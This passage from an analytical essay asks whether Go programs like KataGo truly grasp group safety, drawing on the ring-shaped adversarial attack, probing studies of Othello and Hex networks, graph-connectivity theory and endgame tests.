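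Another result from Hex helps explain why self-play did not teach the network about rings. The program's play on the test boards began to improve before the probes did. Lovering and colleagues infer that the search discovers a concept first and the network then learns it by imitating the search. The search must therefore reach the moves that show why the concept matters. On the Hex boards those moves are only a few turns away, but the capture of a ring can be too many moves ahead for KataGo's search to find. If KataGo learns the same way, it should learn the positions just before a capture first, and Wu saw it improve in that order once its training included rings.

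In ordinary games KataGo seems to use its judgement of group safety, since it makes eyes for groups in danger and attacks groups without eyes. This behaviour is weaker evidence than Du's experiment on ladders in Leela Zero, where changing a single channel changed the choice of move. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on group safety in KataGo. Lovering and colleagues did not run one for Hex either, and they acknowledge they have not shown that failing to recognise a concept on a board causes the program to play badly there.

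Language models for Go can fail at a much earlier stage, when judging whether a group is in atari. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested one such model on boards with small local changes that should have altered the answer. The model did not reliably change its judgement to match, and it was less accurate on larger groups. Size alone would probably cause this model to misjudge a large ring, so a test on rings would need open groups of the same size for comparison. KataGo's network avoids this problem because ordinary code marks every group in atari for it.

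*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* also cites earlier work in which Go language models chose good moves but explained them inaccurately and misused Go terms. In such models, good play and correct use of the terms can each occur without the other, so neither is sufficient evidence that a model has the concept.

### Hidden boards and bundles of heuristics

A network trained on the board game Othello is the usual example in debates about whether neural networks learn models of the world or only collections of shortcuts. Li and colleagues introduced it in 2022 and 2023. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes it as a transformer with 25 million parameters, trained on sequences of random legal moves to predict which moves are legal next. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) emphasises, nobody gave the network the rules, and its input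 never included the board.

Even so, probes can recover the board from OthelloGPT's activations. According to research reviewed in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, the network first updates this internal board and then uses it to predict the legal moves. Li and colleagues also edited the internal board directly. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts these edits as evidence that the network uses its internal board, even for positions that could not arise in ordinary play.

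The Othello network therefore passes the tests of readability and use, and the edits to unreachable boards are some evidence of coverage. But *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) cites closer studies that found the network also relies on many brittle heuristics. It concludes that a network can contain a world model that explains only part of its behaviour.

KataGo plausibly computes one estimate of each group's safety and bases its play on it. If so, changing that estimate should change its moves sensibly. The estimate would be wrong for a ring-shaped group, and the network would play as if the ring were safe. This fits how KataGo loses, since it plays reasonable moves elsewhere on the board while its ring is in danger. But the network may instead use many separate rules for different shapes, with no single estimate to correct. Training on one kind of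 ring would then do little to help with other kinds, which is roughly what happened when new adversaries attacked the retrained networks.

The comparison with Othello has two limits. An Othello move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces, so nothing in the rules resembles following a group around a loop. The Othello network also learned from random games, which include many strange boards that good players would avoid. After its earliest stages, KataGo learned mainly from games between strong players, in which large rings are rare. An Othello network trained only on expert games and tested on strange boards would be a closer comparison.

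*Map Users and Mapmakers* also warns against inferring too much from evidence that a network uses a representation. It discusses the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who took the Othello result to show that language models build world models and, to some degree, understand the world. The evidence supports Ng if understanding just means using the representation on the kinds of boards that researchers tested. It does not support the claim that the network could learn new distinctions as a child would. By the same standard, the evidence supports saying that KataGo judges the safety of groups like those in its training games. Any claim about groups in general needs separate evidence, and KataGo's errors with ring-shaped groups count against it.

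*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* is similarly cautious about networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. It finds no sign that such networks understand arithmetic beyond that task.

### When a network learns the exact rule

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) bears more directly on groups and rings, because stones and the links between them form a graph. It studies whether a transformer can learn to tell which points of a graph are connected. It proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve the problem exactly as long as no two connected points are more than 3^L links apart. Training on graphs within this limit pushes the transformer towards the exact method, while training on graphs that exceed it pushes the transformer towards a shortcut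 based on how many links each point has. In experiments, both simplified and standard transformers learned the exact method when the training graphs were kept within the limit.

Stones in a 20-stone ring are at most ten links apart, and by the theorem three layers are enough for a distance of 27. The 16-layer transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained for Go has far more layers than the theorem would require for any group on the board. If the theorem applied directly, the network should have learned exactly which stones belong together, even in a ring, but it misjudged rings.

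One likely reason is that Ye and colleagues trained their networks specifically on connectivity, while a Go network learns about connections only as far as they help it predict moves and results. A network could also correctly identify which stones are connected but miscount their liberties.

The exact method is equivalent to multiplying a table of links by itself repeatedly. Each entry in the table's t-th power is the number of t-step routes between two points. Two opposite stones on a 20-stone ring are joined by two ten-step routes, one in each direction, so their entry in the tenth power is 2. For the end stones of a straight line of 11 stones, it is 1. To decide whether stones connect, a network only has to check that the entry is above zero, which it is for both pairs. But if the network also used the entries as weights when adding up liberties, it would count the opposite stone's liberties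 twice on the ring, so an exact method for connections could still lead to a wrong liberty count.

A network that relied on the shortcut should judge open and closed rings almost alike. Nearly every stone in a thin ring has two neighbours of its own colour, and opening the ring changes this number for only two of the remaining stones. KataGo's evaluation changes sharply between the open and closed rings, so this particular shortcut cannot explain its error.

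### A flawed version of the concept or none

Tseng and colleagues hold that the best Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, a feature amateurs learn easily. They add that people can easily explain to novices how to defend against the attack. A program so much stronger than any human ought to be able to learn the same defence.

The adversaries' win rates show that the networks do not judge rings reliably. Finding out whether the networks represent rings at all would require examining their internals. There is some evidence that they do, because the evaluation changes sharply when one stone closes a ring. Information about the loop must therefore affect the output somehow, even if only through a mistaken count. A probe trained to detect closed rings might succeed, perhaps by detecting that mistake. Rings would then be readable from the network's activations, but the network would still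 fail to judge which of them are safe.

Commenting on Du's research, Wu wrote that Leela Zero's trouble with large groups in atari suggests that the network learns heuristics built on other heuristics. These work almost all the time, but they combine in so many ways that training never corrects all the rare cases where they fail. On this view, the network may have no single concept of safety that is either right or wrong.

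The discussion under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* connects the attack to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that certain concepts fit the world so well that very different learners will converge on them. The post treats the attack as evidence against the hypothesis. Its author had been certain that strong programs would learn liberties and living groups robustly, because Go has simple rules and few basic concepts.

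Commenters disagreed about how damaging this weakness is. One argued that KataGo had learned a concept very close to liberties but distinct from it. The two agree almost everywhere in normal play, but an opponent can exploit the positions where they differ. If a concept is natural in the strong sense, a corrupted version should be harder to learn. Another commenter thought it fair to say that KataGo had almost learned the concept, but that its version wasn't robust. A third said the network had a flawed approximation of the idea that groups with two eyes live.

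Wu replied that two simple concepts were available to the network, and that normal games contain very little evidence to tell them apart. One is the human concept, which counts each liberty of a group once. The other counts liberties by walking along the stones without marking which ones have been visited. The human concept is mathematically more elegant, but the walk is easier to compute. Wu presents this as a hypothesis that has not been directly confirmed.

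If he is right, the attack does not refute the idea that learners converge. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, MiniGo and the transformer all misjudge rings in the same direction as KataGo, although different teams trained them. They may well have converged on the version of the concept that is easier to compute. A defender of the hypothesis would then have to explain why the human version is more natural.

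The comparison also favours humans in a way that the discussion overlooks. People learn the concept of a liberty in their first lesson, when somebody tells them the capture rule and they count the liberties of a few groups on the board, rather than working it out from the results of millions of games. A fairer test of the hypothesis would use people who had only seen game records and had to infer which groups were safe.

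One commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the attack. The adversary started from random weights, but people can describe what it learned in ordinary Go terms, such as living groups and capturing races. It might have won through slightly odd moves that nobody could explain. Its plan does seem to depend on real features of the game, but this shows only that its behaviour fits human concepts. It can hardly have learned those concepts in full, since it loses to novices.

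Another question in the post is whether KataGo has one or two faults that more training could remove, or a vast number of them. Later attacks suggest something in between. Tseng and colleagues report that most of the reliable attacks were variants of the ring attack, which points to one large fault rather than many unrelated ones. But that fault has so many variants that the developers have had to keep adding new positions to its training. The gift attack is also unrelated to that fault.

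### Russell, Marcus and the question of average play

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-authored the paper by Wang and colleagues. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that the superhuman performance of deep learning systems "may sometimes be illusory" because they may fail in situations that differ from their training data. He contrasted the Go attack with altered photographs that fool image classifiers. The photographs are in some sense unnatural, whereas the Go attack uses only legal moves that would not trouble a human opponent.

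Russell also said that an average human player can beat the programs this way, which is an exaggeration. Pelrine's rank of 6 dan is roughly equivalent to an international master in chess, according to *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. An average player would probably find the defence, but carrying out the attack takes much more skill.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus went further in *David beats Go-liath*, writing that he had always wondered whether AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, deeply understood Go or relied on massive amounts of data. He argues that "deep" in deep learning refers to the number of layers and does not imply conceptual depth. He also quotes Russell's remark to the Financial Times that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines".

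Marcus is right that a good record does not prove understanding, but the ring attack does not show that KataGo relies on memorised examples. Games of Go rarely repeat beyond the opening, so KataGo regularly faces positions that never occurred in its training, and it plays them well. It must have learned something general, even if what it learned does not extend to every shape.

Defenders of KataGo usually argue that its failures under deliberate attack are weak evidence of how well it normally plays. It is certainly strong in ordinary games. Shin Jinseo's two wins against it came with a two-stone handicap, which Lantz describes as roughly one extra move at the start. Russell's word "illusory" therefore fits the assumption that KataGo has no elementary weaknesses better than the program's strength.

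KataGo also makes mistakes when nobody is trying to exploit it. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compared it with a program that solves certain endgames exactly. In the test positions, most of the board already belongs to one player, and only a few small areas remain undecided. The hardest set consists of 22 problems in which White wins by half a point with perfect play. Husna and Müller also separated the undecided areas more clearly so that the solver could handle them, and generated easier positions from the resulting ones. The table shows how often a strong KataGo network chose a correct move.

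| Positions | Number | Correct without search | Correct with 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfectly played games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one large problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

More search did not always help. As Husna and Müller increased the search from 100 to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. In one problem, KataGo found a winning move with a small search but switched to a losing one with a larger search. It gave high winning chances to both winning and losing moves, so it could not tell them apart. In matches against the exact solver from positions in the third row of the table, KataGo kept its win in 90.8% of games using 500 visits per move.

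These errors involve the relative value of small moves, not the safety of groups, and they decide the game only because the puzzles leave a margin of half a point. They are still relevant because they show KataGo approximating a quantity that has an exact answer. The team concludes that the network has not learned the correct relative values of certain moves and often prefers a simple capture that is worth slightly less. This fits Wu's description of heuristics that nearly always work. Unlike the ring attack, these puzzles do not show that KataGo plays worse than a human amateur, because the team tested no human players.

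### Degrees, intuition and counting

Perhaps whether KataGo has the concept should be treated as a matter of degree. McGrath and colleagues found no clear score at which a network starts to have a concept, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* likewise allows for approximate world models. In Go Magic's interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. By that standard, it would have moved closer to having the concept.

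How fully KataGo has the concept of a safe group depends on how cases are weighted. If every position from ordinary games counts equally, the 2022 network was already almost perfect, because a rule that fails on large rings still works more than 99.9% of the time. The network did much worse if each kind of group counts equally, since there are a great many kinds of large ring. Average playing strength depends on the first measure, but the second is closer to what people usually mean by having a concept, because a definition applies to rare cases as much as to common ones.

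Human intuition about rings is imperfect too. Players often use the rule of thumb that an eye in the middle of the board is probably false if the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonally next to it. In the Go Magic interview, Wu explains that this rule fails for the two-headed dragon, and that people sometimes ask why such a group isn't dead.

People and networks may start with similar shortcuts and make similar mistakes on cyclic groups. But according to Wu, a person usually understands the idea soon after somebody explains it, while a network needs many examples. A person can also stop trusting the shortcut and check, by counting the group's liberties or imagining the opponent's moves one by one.

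KataGo's search applies the capture rule correctly to groups of any shape, so with unlimited time it would find whether any cyclic group is safe. One could therefore argue that the program as a whole has the concept of a safe group and only its learned judgement lacks it.

This argument relies too heavily on the search. With unlimited time, the same search would play perfectly even with an untrained network that evaluated positions at random. If perfect play with unlimited time were enough to have the concept of a safe group, any program with the rules of Go and a complete search would have it, no matter how badly it played in practice.

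A human player who notices that a large group has no clear eyes can decide to examine that group, but KataGo's search has no separate step for checking a group. Although the program has exact rules for capture, it relies on its mistaken judgement of the ring to decide where to apply them.
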